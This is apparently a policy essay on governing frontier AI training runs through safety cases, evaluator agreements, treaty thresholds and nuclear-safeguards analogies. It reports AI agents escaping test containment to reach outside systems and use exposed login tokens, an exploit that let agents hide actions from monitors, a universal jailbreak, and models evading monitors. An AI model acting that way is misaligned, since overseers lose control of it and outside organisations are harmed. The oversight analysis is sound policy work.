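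It starts with the developer's claim, which for the invented run might be that the model will not seriously damage any computer outside the cluster during reinforcement learning. This is narrower than claiming that the model is safe, and much easier to test.

Next, the developer divides the claim into parts that evidence can support and argues that serious damage would require three protections to fail.

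| Part of the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model has no route out of the cluster | Testers spend a month trying to get out with the latest checkpoint and fail |
| If it found a route, monitors would notice within 30 minutes | Monitors catch 194 of 200 planted escape attempts |
| In 30 minutes it could do little harm | The checkpoint succeeds in 1 of 50 simulated attacks on outside systems |

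Then someone else reviews the case. Suppose the reviewer puts the chance that the model finds a way out at 2%. The monitors missed 6 of 200 planted attempts, or 3%, so the developer multiplies the two figures and gets a 0.06% chance of an escape that nobody notices in time. But this is valid only if the two failures are independent. A model good enough at hacking to find a way out may also be good at hiding from monitors. If the monitors would miss half of such a model's attempts, the chance rises to 1%, about 17 times the developer's figure.

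The reviewer should therefore ask for planted attempts that also try to evade the monitors. In their pilot, METR and Redwood found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. Surprises are just as possible in the first row of the table, as with the model that contacted a chatbot in September.

The reviewer can accept the safety case, reject it or accept it with conditions. Here they might accept it only up to 2e26 FLOP, because the tests used an early checkpoint and a more capable one might do better against the same defences. The developer would then repeat the tests during the halt. The safety case also helps decide which changes need new consent. Fixing a bug wouldn't affect the evidence in the table, but giving the model a web browser would contradict the first row.

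### OpenAI's own safety cases and reviews

OpenAI now accepts much of this for its own training. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case. The company called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, since new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

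Its initial guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and have a live monitor that can page someone and pause a run automatically. They should also track whether models recognise they are being tested, and set thresholds that block a run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment.

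By November OpenAI had gone further. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each new stage. During research, the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it is less sure that the model is aligned. Alignment and system-level controls matter more once the model gets wider access. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

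This is good evidence that a developer can fit safety cases into its ordinary work, though it does not show that OpenAI's cases are any good. The company writes them, approves them and can change the criteria whenever it likes. An agreement with an agency would require at least one approval from outside the company and stop it from relaxing the criteria during a run.

### The agreements with outside evaluators

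Outsiders have tested OpenAI's models since GPT-4. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists independent evaluations, reviews of the company's methods, and probing by subject-matter experts. The agreements of November 2026 go deeper, and the one with METR is the closest existing practice to an agreement on each training run.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can sample checkpoints and see records from training, testing and monitoring, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed access. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes these terms at length. They define the run and METR's access, but do not cap computation,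 list permitted changes or set stopping conditions.

Apollo's assessment resembles a safety case review. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out this behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce gets about six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

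In September Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. thezvi welcomes the November agreements, which OpenAI signed voluntarily, but concludes that they fall well short of that promise. They are short pilots that don't give evaluators access to the company's Slack messages, and none includes a check on whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the evaluators' teams and chooses which staff they can speak to. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

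Even full employee access would not give the evaluators legal power to demand a document that OpenAI withholds or to stop the run. If METR found something alarming in a checkpoint, it would have to persuade OpenAI to act, or publish what its terms allow and hope that someone else would act.

OpenAI's agreements with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute involve public bodies, but they are voluntary and cover models and products rather than single training runs. Such agreements can allow a model to be released before its safeguards are properly tested, as happened in April 2026. The UK institute found a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting around a model's safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state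 of government evals*. A clause delaying release until the institute had finished that test would have prevented this.

OpenAI's leaders have since suggested something similar for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. The text leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have. Agreements between a state and a developer on single training runs would be one way to carry out the proposal, though it does not call for them.

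### Where one run ends

An agreement on a single run assumes that the run has an end, and this is becoming less true. Ball notes that developers already update their models' weights almost weekly, and that researchers are working on models that would learn continually. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes the same trend towards updating models without full retraining. Ball thinks regulators should oversee the whole company, including its internal models and research practices, instead of single runs. A developer could also exploit the ambiguity about what counts as one run by dividing a large run into several small ones, each starting from the previous one's checkpoint.

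Careful drafting deals with part of this. Suppose the developer finishes the invented run at 5e26 FLOP and then updates the model every week, with 1e24 FLOP each time. If updates count towards the original total, the 10% allowance covers 50 of them, nearly a year's worth, before the developer needs fresh consent. The developer can't avoid the limit by dividing the run into pieces, because the definition includes every job that starts from an earlier checkpoint. Small updates can still matter a great deal, for instance by teaching the model to use a new tool, so the list of permitted changes has to apply to them too.

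But if a model learned all the time, the parties would have to renegotiate constantly or make a standing agreement covering the developer's work over several years. Ball would then be largely right about which unit to govern. Agreements on single runs make the most sense for large, planned stages of training, such as the reinforcement learning run that METR is examining.

### Bargaining after the money is spent

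By the halt at 2e26 FLOP, the developer has done 40% of the computation. If costs accrue evenly, it has spent $120 million of its $300 million, and each day of waiting costs about $2.6 million unless the chips can be used for other work. The fifteen days it agreed to could cost nearly $39 million. An agency that asks for another test at this point has a lot of leverage, and a developer that expects this may refuse to sign the agreement. Officials face pressure too, since few would want to explain why they ended a project after a national champion had spent $120 million on it.

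The parties can reduce the problem by fixing the tests, the deadlines and the consequences of each result before the run starts, with an arbitrator to settle disputes within days. They can also gather more evidence before the expensive part of the run. OpenAI did this during its August pause, using smaller-scale training to check the model's behaviour and its own safeguards. According to InfoCom, Anthropic has delayed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, though it said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. Developers can evidently accept some delay before a run begins.

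Part of the case for agreements on each training run is that important facts emerge during the run, but the parties cannot decide in advance what should follow from something they haven't thought of. They can usefully agree on who will decide and how quickly, though whoever has more to lose from a halt will still be in a weaker bargaining position.

Before the run starts, the agency usually has less bargaining power than the developer, because the developer can refuse to sign. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI researcher whom thezvi quotes, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had already promised far more. A government could strengthen its agency's position with a statute that bans frontier runs without an agreement. But the developer would then lose its freedom to refuse, and the agreement would be much closer to a permit.

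### Reviewers who depend on the developer

Evaluators may be too lenient because they depend on developers for future access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot with several developers, acknowledges that METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, and calls for clearer standards on what evaluators and the public should learn. A reader, citing one of the report's footnotes, commented that companies could withdraw silently at any time and that METR held back unflattering claims to protect working relationships. Money can also be involved. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

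The reviews have had some value despite this dependence. METR and Redwood reported serious flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system even though they had agreed to publish only a summary. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Apollo has better disclosure terms. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions.

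A public agency could choose the evaluators itself, pay them and rotate them between developers. But its own officials would still meet the same few companies year after year, and some would hope to work for them. Publishing the agreements would help, because outsiders could then see whether one company keeps getting easier terms.

Reviewers also need enough time and expertise to challenge the developer's claims. Mother Jones reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and left much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. An agency in the same position would mostly have to accept the developer's account, even if the agency's officials were honest.

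### People outside the agreement

Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents, and an agreement between OpenAI and an agency would not have given it one. The usual reply is that the agency acts for the public, as it does when it grants a permit. It can publish a draft, invite comments and leave injured people free to sue. German administrative law is stricter. An agreement that interferes with a third party's rights takes effect only once that person consents in writing. An agency could get consent from a neighbour whose garden would lose light, but not from everyone a frontier model might harm.

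In return for a developer's agreement, the agency could offer protection from tort claims. That may be very valuable to the developer, but the claims belong to the people who might be hurt. Ball could reply that developers would have to meet a higher standard of care in exchange, so there should be fewer victims, and that a legislature would have approved the trade. An agency negotiating over one run has no such mandate, so it would do better to offer things it controls, such as faster decisions and its experts' time.

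An agreement with one developer also doesn't cover a rival's training run. In an essay OpenAI published in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company would hold back further scaling on its own as needed, but that "broader interventions are required". OpenAI has also complained that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. An agency could offer every frontier developer the same core terms and negotiate only the tests, thresholds and dates for each run. If all the developers signed, the core terms would work much like a general rule, but the developer with the weakest safeguards would have the most reason to refuse.

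## The case for general rules that call for individual decisions

An agency that offers every developer the same core terms could also ask the legislature to put those terms into a statute. The statute would define which training runs need a closer look, and an official would decide about each one. Road law already combines general rules with individual decisions in this way, since the turbine blade in the earlier example needs a permit only because it exceeds a general limit on length.

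Supporters of combining general rules with individual decisions for frontier AI can point out that the two require different knowledge. A legislature can write the general rule knowing only roughly where danger might begin, but an official judging a particular training run needs to know which tools the model will get, how well the monitors work and who can reach the weights. The rule also spares small developers from dealing with the official and lets large ones know in advance that they will have to. The EU's AI Act contains a modest version of this combination, since a provider above the compute threshold can argue that its own model presents no systemic risk.

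Lawmakers who like this approach still have to settle how detailed the general rule should be, what should trigger an individual decision, and what happens if the official doesn't decide in time.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues would have legislators start by requiring developers to reduce risks to an acceptable level, or to make their systems safe and secure, without prescribing how. Regulators and independent third parties would then closely monitor how each developer complies. A developer might have to submit a safety case before deploying a new system, and some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Meanwhile, governments would urgently build their own expertise until they could assess a safety case without outside help. As good practices emerged, regulators would turn more of them into specific rules.

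At first, decisions about particular developers would determine most of what the principle requires. They would also lower the cost of writing a rule, in Kaplow's sense, because a regulator that has reviewed thirty arrangements for protecting model weights already knows much of what the rule should require.

Some practices are ready for specific rules sooner than others. Schuett and colleagues reviewed nine and thought that requirements for reporting ordinary software flaws could already be fairly specific, because companies have long paid outsiders to report them. A rule could protect the people who report flaws and let them publish after a set number of days. Rules on preventing misuse need looser wording because the best techniques keep changing. A standard-setting body could name an objective, such as a certain resistance to jailbreaks, and let developers choose how to reach it. Requirements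 for checking training data should also stay abstract for now, because nobody understands the full range of risks that a dataset can pose.

American nuclear regulation largely went in the opposite direction. In-house experts began with concrete rules, which the regulator later modified to follow a more principle-based approach. Schuett and colleagues accept that starting mainly with rules might be better where adequate safety measures already exist, where people outside the regulated companies can invent them about as well as the companies can, and where legal certainty is a key aim. They didn't think frontier AI met these conditions in 2024.

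Their proposal rests on seven assumptions. Most of them still hold in late 2026, though some have weakened.

| Assumption | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Holds. OpenAI's model for long-running tasks failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. |
| Many safety practices are still new | Mostly holds. Researchers report no stable consensus, although OpenAI now links every agentic research job to a safety case. |
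| Developers are best placed to invent better practices | Mostly holds, but METR and Redwood found serious flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Holds. OpenAI itself complains about making costly safety decisions without knowing whether rivals do the same. |
| Regulators have limited expertise and information | Partly holds. Public testers have become more capable, but much of their access still depends on consent. |
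| Regulators can assess practices better than they can set detailed rules | Plausible, with little direct evidence. |
| Developers can handle legal uncertainty | Holds for the largest companies. |

Regulators' expertise has probably changed the most, judging by the testing that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute now do. Their access to information has improved less evenly, since the European Commission can demand documents while CAISI still depends on voluntary agreements. A government could give its regulator that access through a short statute, long before it knew enough to write detailed safety rules.

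The claim that regulators assess better than they prescribe is harder to check. In the earlier safety case example, a reviewer who didn't know how to build a better monitor could still see that two protections might fail together, which is the kind of advantage Schuett and colleagues have in mind. But OpenAI approves its own safety cases, so its experience is little evidence of how a public regulator would do. A reviewer might also overlook whatever is missing from a polished argument by people who know the system far better.

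When Schuett and colleagues assumed that companies could cope with legal uncertainty, they were thinking of companies with millions of customers and market values in the billions. OpenAI can wait for a Californian court to decide what safeguards it should have had, but a start-up with forty employees might not survive the wait. The assumption therefore depends on a threshold that exempts such small companies from the rules.

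The case for starting with principles is therefore still fairly good, but it doesn't justify deciding every requirement case by case. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a regulator would hardly need to review thirty more safety cases before requiring every developer to isolate agents during hacking tests.

### Three bands of training computation

A much stricter version of the layered approach comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of artificial superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The drafters say they are inexperienced in international law and that their numbers are best guesses.

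*Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It divides training runs into three bands. Anyone may train with less than 1e22 FLOP without oversight. A state must report any run between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP, including runs by private companies, to a new international agency before the run starts. The agency receives all the training code and an estimate of the computation, and its staff can examine the data under supervision. It can ask for checkpoints, approve a list of small changes in advance, and order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved, but the agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice.

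The draft bans training above 1e24 FLOP. The agency can make exceptions for activities such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, if two thirds of its executive council agree. Post-training has a lower limit of 1e23 FLOP, which also covers any further training of a model that existed before the treaty.

For example, a hypothetical university that wants to train a small translation model with 5e21 FLOP could simply begin.

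A company might want to train a model from scratch to read hospital scans, using 3e23 FLOP. Its government files the report on 1 March. If the agency has not responded by 31 March, the company can start. But the agency could give notice on 30 March that it needs more time, and do so again later, and the government could appeal only to the agency's director or council. The deadline therefore protects applicants less than it appears to.

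The company might try to save money by starting from a model that someone released before the treaty. The same 3e23 FLOP would then count as post-training and be three times the ceiling. This makes some sense, because the company would be adding to whatever the old model can do. The drafters also accept that nobody can recall public weights, so they try to prevent large modifications instead.

The third run is the frontier run of 5e26 FLOP from the earlier sections. It is 500 times the ban threshold, so the developer would need ten votes on a council of fifteen for an exception. The council would be unlikely to grant one, because the treaty's purpose is to stop runs like this. Article IV is therefore effectively a ban for today's frontier developers, and the individual decisions mostly concern much smaller models. A legislature that wanted to permit frontier training under supervision could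 use the same three bands, but it would have to raise the thresholds considerably.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a later version of the draft that changes little for the university or the frontier developer, but under it the hospital company faces a very different procedure.

| | Website draft | Later version |
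|---|---|---|
| **Who approves a run in the middle band** | The agency, or its silence for 30 days | Inspectors for the United States and for China, both in writing |
| **Permitted techniques** | No list | Only those on a whitelist |
| **Exceptions to the ban** | Two thirds of the council | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes it |
| **Who learns about declared runs** | The agency, unless it finds a breach | The agency, the United States and China |

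A hospital company in Spain would thus need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector before it could begin, and either could refuse or demand changes. The whitelist should make the inspectors' work easier, since they can compare the code with a list instead of judging every method from scratch. But a new safety technique would also have to wait until someone added it to the list.

The drafters would rather limit what models can do, but they limit computation instead because it is known before training. Their ban starts slightly below the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3e24 FLOP, and by their count 50 to 100 models had already passed 1e24 FLOP by mid-2025. The thresholds can change without a new treaty. If waiting would create a security risk, the agency's director can change them immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves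 it.

### How nuclear safeguards divide the work

Nuclear safeguards are the most developed precedent for this combination. Through these safeguards, which include accounting, seals, cameras and inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material peacefully. Under a general rule in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), each member without nuclear weapons must negotiate and conclude an individual safeguards agreement with the agency (IAEA, 2022).

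*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153, is a model with nearly all the clauses that a state and the IAEA need for a safeguards agreement. The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The IAEA promises to protect industrial secrets and to ask only for the information it needs. The state may object to particular inspectors, and either side can take most disputes to arbitration. But if the IAEA's board considers an action urgent, it can call on the state to act before any dispute is over. Each state concludes its own agreement on this model, and later amendments need the consent of both sides.

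Subsidiary arrangements, the next layer down, specify how the procedures apply in practice. The European Commission's *UK / Euratom / IAEA Agreement* (1979) presented a set for the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons but had volunteered for safeguards. This set had the same structure as the one for the seven European Community members without nuclear weapons and differed in only a few parts.

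Finally, a facility attachment sets out the details for a single plant, including where inspectors take measurements, which records the operator keeps and how often inspections happen. Inspectors can count the fuel assemblies in a reactor, but in a factory that handles uranium powder they have to weigh containers and take samples. The two plants therefore need different attachments, even though the state's basic promise is the same at both.

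An older system relied much more on individual agreements. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints that system's main document, INFCIRC/66, which dates from 1965. According to the IAEA, these agreements cover only specified facilities or materials and any special nuclear material that those facilities produce. A state could accept safeguards on an imported reactor and build another one without them. An agreement on a single training run has the same gap, because it doesn't cover the developer's next run. After the NPT entered into force in 1970, the emphasis of safeguards moved to a state's whole fuel cycle. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, still have agreements of the older kind.

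The newer agreements cover far more material but are more permissive about military use. INFCIRC/66 agreements rule out any military purpose for the items they cover, while INFCIRC/153 is concerned with nuclear explosives. Under INFCIRC/153, a state can therefore withdraw material from safeguards for a submarine reactor, once it has arranged with the IAEA when safeguards will stop and resume. A general law on frontier AI would probably have to deal with similar requests from armed forces.

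The system has also struggled with material that states don't declare. Iran's secret programme became public in 2002 because an exiled opposition group exposed it, as Wasil and colleagues recount, and IAEA inspectors confirmed the violations only afterwards. The IAEA now aims to give assurance about undeclared activities as well, under an additional protocol that gives it more information and wider access, but this is much harder than checking declarations. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* reports that at the end of 2020 the agency could give the full assurance for 72 of the 131 states that had both a safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, and was still evaluating the other 59. Those figures are old, and an open evaluation doesn't show that a state is hiding anything, but they suggest how long a reviewer can take to establish that something is absent.

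### What could replace eight kilograms

Under INFCIRC/153, safeguards aim to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in time. The IAEA puts the significant quantity at 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Each is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacturing.

This makes the risk unusually easy to typify. The common cause is that somebody diverts material, the common measure is its mass, and the common remedy is to keep accounts and inspect them. Plutonium is also created and lost only through physical processes, so inspectors can calculate how much should be there. Suppose a plant starts the year with 40 kg, receives 30 kg and ships 25 kg. It should have 45 kg left. If inspectors find 44.2 kg, then 0.8 kg is unaccounted for, which is a tenth of a significant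 quantity. The gap may only be a measurement error, but inspectors know from its size how worried to be.

Even here, one number isn't enough for every plant. If a large plant processes 800 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 8 kg. Inspectors there need better instruments, more frequent checks or cameras, and the facility attachment can provide for them.

No measure in AI works quite as well. Engineers can also estimate training computation before they start, but the same amount produces more capable systems over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If plutonium behaved the same way, the 8 kg would shrink to about 0.9 kg after two years, and the IAEA would constantly have to rewrite its figures.

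Model weights might seem the closest equivalent to plutonium, since a thief who has them has the model, but an inventory check wouldn't reveal their theft. Weights are a file, and copying a file leaves the original in place, whereas a plant that loses 8 kg of plutonium has a shortfall in its accounts.

Chips are probably the best candidate because they are physical and expensive, come from few manufacturers, and can be counted by inspectors. The MIRI draft would require states to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared facility. States would also have to register the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. The IAEA already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, so an inspectorate on this scale is at least conceivable.

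But counting chips wouldn't show how people use them, and a cluster below the limit can still do a lot of computation. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s take about a week to perform 1e22 operations. At that speed, the chips would need about two years to reach the general ban at 1e24, which offers some protection. They would pass the lower ceiling for post-training in about ten weeks, though, with no inspector watching. An AI agency would have to combine chip counts with checks on how people use the chips, as the draft proposes.

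A test of dangerous capabilities more directly reflects what people fear. For example, it could measure how often a model completes a simulated attack on a power company. But developers can't run it until a model is at least partly trained, and a low score may mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough. The results can help an official decide about a particular model, but they come too late to trigger the duty to apply.

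### A bad threshold and an overloaded reviewer

A sceptic can object that combining rules with individual decisions also combines their faults. Some dangerous runs will go ahead because the threshold misses them, and others because the reviewer wrongly approves them.

Suppose that developers plan 100 runs in a year, of which 10 are dangerous. A compute threshold covers 8 of the dangerous runs and 32 harmless ones. A reviewer with enough time recognises 90% of the dangerous runs it examines, while an overloaded reviewer recognises only 50%. Either kind of reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of the harmless runs. These figures are invented, and the results are averages.

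| System | Dangerous runs stopped, of 10 | Harmless runs stopped, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban every run above the threshold | 8 | 32 |
| Review all 100 runs, overloaded | 5 | 9 |
| Review the 40 runs above the threshold, with enough time | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Review the same 40 runs, overloaded | 4 | 3.2 |

The sceptic is right that the combination stops fewer dangerous runs than a ban at the same threshold. With a capable reviewer, though, it stops only 0.8 fewer and lets developers go ahead with about 29 more harmless runs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a dangerous run could be. For someone who thinks a single one might kill everybody, as the MIRI drafters do, stopping 0.8 more is worth blocking almost any number of harmless projects. Someone who mainly fears costly cyberattacks might accept the extra risk so that the harmless runs can go ahead.

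If the reviewer is overloaded, however, the combination stops only four dangerous runs, fewer than a hurried review of everything would stop. The two faults can also make each other worse. Suppose the legislature lowers the threshold to catch all 10 dangerous runs, along with 60 harmless ones. The reviewer now has 70 files instead of 40. If its success rate drops from 90% to 65%, it stops 6.5 dangerous runs, down from 7.2, even though the threshold has improved. A legislature that lowers a threshold therefore also has to pay for more reviewers.

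The two parts can also correct each other. Scher and colleagues want the agency to monitor medium-sized runs, partly to see how quickly algorithms are improving and adjust the thresholds. An agency that only enforced a ban would learn much less about runs just below the threshold. Standard documents also reduce the reviewer's work. The British arrangements, for example, reused a structure that the IAEA had already agreed with other states.

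Lawmakers can also decide who bears the consequences when a reviewer is overloaded. If silence counts as approval, the public bears the risk of runs that nobody has examined, whereas requiring a signature leaves developers paying for idle chips while they wait. The law could treat silence as approval for runs just above the threshold and require a signature for the largest ones.

The nuclear precedent is of limited help with the reviewer's hardest task, which would be judging whether a frontier training run is safe enough to continue. IAEA inspectors mainly check whether material is where it should be, and INFCIRC/153 requires them to state how much is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. They don't have to decide whether a reactor is safe enough to run. Article IV gives the reviewer little guidance, since it lets the agency pause a run over "worrisome" capabilities or behaviours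 without defining them. Two inspectors could disagree about the same checkpoint, and the developer could not have predicted either decision.

Fuller's complaint about rulers who never arrive at rules would apply to much of that work, even though a precise threshold determined which cases it covered. The legislature could reduce the problem by asking officials narrower questions, such as whether the monitors caught at least 98% of planted escape attempts, including attempts by a model trying to hide them. In the earlier safety case, the monitors caught 97%, so the developer would have to improve them before it could start.

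## Do frontier AI risks recur in typical forms?

Requiring every company's monitors to catch 98% of planted escape attempts makes sense only if escapes at different companies are fairly alike. If one company's agents escape because they misunderstand a test, and another's because training has rewarded them for cheating, the same threshold could burden one company needlessly and leave the problem at the other unsolved.

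A risk is typical enough for a general rule if its cause recurs, a common measure detects it, and the same remedy works across developers. If a risk meets only some of these conditions, a narrower rule may still be possible. For example, if developers can all measure the risk but need different remedies, a statute can require them to test and report, and let an official decide what each one does next. If nobody can measure the risk, a statute can't require much more than "adequate precautions".

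Two dangers of the same kind can also differ in how bad they are. Ziosi and colleagues explain that ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Both can vary a lot among models that could cause the same sort of harm.

### What developers' policies have in common

Most leading developers publish a safety policy, which explains how they test models for severe risks and what safeguards they will add if a model becomes too capable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 of them. The December 2025 edition was still the latest on METR's list of publications in early November 2026, although Anthropic has since replaced the policy it covers. A count of the risks that METR lists gives this picture:

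| Risk | Policies that cover it, of 12 | What they call it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 11 | Biological threats, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Cyberattack | 11, counting one that covers malware | Cyber offence, cyber operations, cybersecurity |
| Loss of control | 8, on a broad reading | Misalignment, autonomous replication, advanced autonomy, automated AI research |

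Three of the eight policies in the last row (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Amazon's) list only AI that automates AI research or improves itself, which could lead to a loss of control but isn't the same thing. Developers agree more about remedies, at least in outline. All 12 policies provide for safeguards at deployment, 11 provide for protecting model weights, and eight set conditions for halting development.

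The overlap among the twelve policies is decent evidence that developers worry about the same dangers, but weaker evidence that the dangers recur. The policies were not developed independently, since METR introduced the idea in 2023 and sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write them. They also mostly describe what could happen rather than what has happened. The similar risk lists in SB 53 and the EU's Code have the same weakness.

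### Biological misuse

The way a model could contribute to a biological weapon is much the same at every developer, because the biology doesn't depend on which company trained the model. The fear is that a model will give someone help they couldn't otherwise get, and that they will use it to make the weapon.

Measuring how much the model helps is harder. Researchers can run an uplift trial, in which some volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task with the model and others with ordinary tools. But developers' policies differ on whose improvement counts, as these thresholds from METR's comparison show.

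| Developer | Who gets the help | What the help lets them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy since replaced) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Create or obtain a weapon and deploy it |
| OpenAI | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known threat |
| Microsoft | "Medium-skilled" people, for example with a science education | Develop and deliver a known threat |
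| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale |

A biology graduate would probably be a novice under OpenAI's policy and medium-skilled under Microsoft's, though the two companies seem to have much the same person in mind. OpenAI compares the model with a baseline of tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind's threshold also requires an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do, which no laboratory trial can provide.

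None of these thresholds contains a number. Suppose that 4 of 50 volunteers finish the task with ordinary tools and 9 of 50 with the model. Anthropic uses the word "significantly" to describe the help that matters and OpenAI uses "meaningful", and reasonable people could disagree about whether either word fits this result. A legislature could choose the volunteers, the baseline and the numerical threshold, and every developer could then run the same trial. A common measure therefore looks achievable, though developers don't share one yet.

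The same safeguards work for every developer that runs its model on its own servers. The developer can filter dangerous requests, check who its customers are and stop thieves from taking the weights. But once a developer has published the weights, users can remove the filters, and nobody can recall the weights. A rule would therefore need a separate provision for models with public weights, probably one that applies before release. This complication is manageable because every developer knows whether it plans to publish the weights.

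Biological misuse therefore does well on measure and remedy, but the evidence that the cause recurs comes mainly from tests and threat models. A legislature would therefore describe the danger largely from expert forecasts. One attack could kill so many people that waiting for a series of incidents would be a poor way to improve the evidence.

### Cyberattacks that people direct

Cyber misuse has a similar cause, and it has at least some history. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, contrasts the Hugging Face attack with an earlier operation in which people directed Claude while it carried out most of the work. An agent that attacks without being asked is a different problem, because the developer has no customer to refuse.

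Developers and public testers already have common ways to measure hacking ability. They give a model a simulated network to break into, or software with a known flaw to exploit, and count how often it succeeds. But some of the test tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes ExploitGym, a set of 898 exploitation tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. If all 198 are impossible, a perfect model would score 78% and never reach a danger threshold set at 90%. Someone would need to check that the tasks can be solved before a regulator based a rule on the score.

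Results can vary within one model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts each at the same network range, a simulated network for practising attacks. One checkpoint completed the range three times and the other six. If the difference is real, an approval based on the weaker checkpoint would have been out of date once the stronger one existed, even though both had the same name.

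Ten attempts are too few to be confident of that. If both checkpoints had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, they would still differ by three or more completions in about 26% of such comparisons. Success on a practice range also doesn't show that a model could defeat people actively defending a real network. The result gives officials more reason to retest new checkpoints than to conclude that the later one was twice as dangerous.

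The remedies overlap across developers too, since all developers can block dangerous requests and limit who gets the strongest tools. But defenders also need those tools. Hugging Face relied substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect the July attack, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. How far to restrict a model depends on how much it helps attackers compared with defenders, which can differ between models. A general rule can require developers to make this comparison, but it is hard to see how it could set the result in advance.

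### Agents that reached outside systems

One form of loss of control occurred several times in 2026, when agents that developers meant to confine to a closed environment reached other organisations' systems. Many other forms have never occurred. The main accounts come from the developers, in OpenAI's technical report and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) adds an outside account of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic gives few exact dates, but the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) places Anthropic's incidents between April and July.

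| Developer and model | Date in 2026 | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents in training | May | Agents used at least six login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online |
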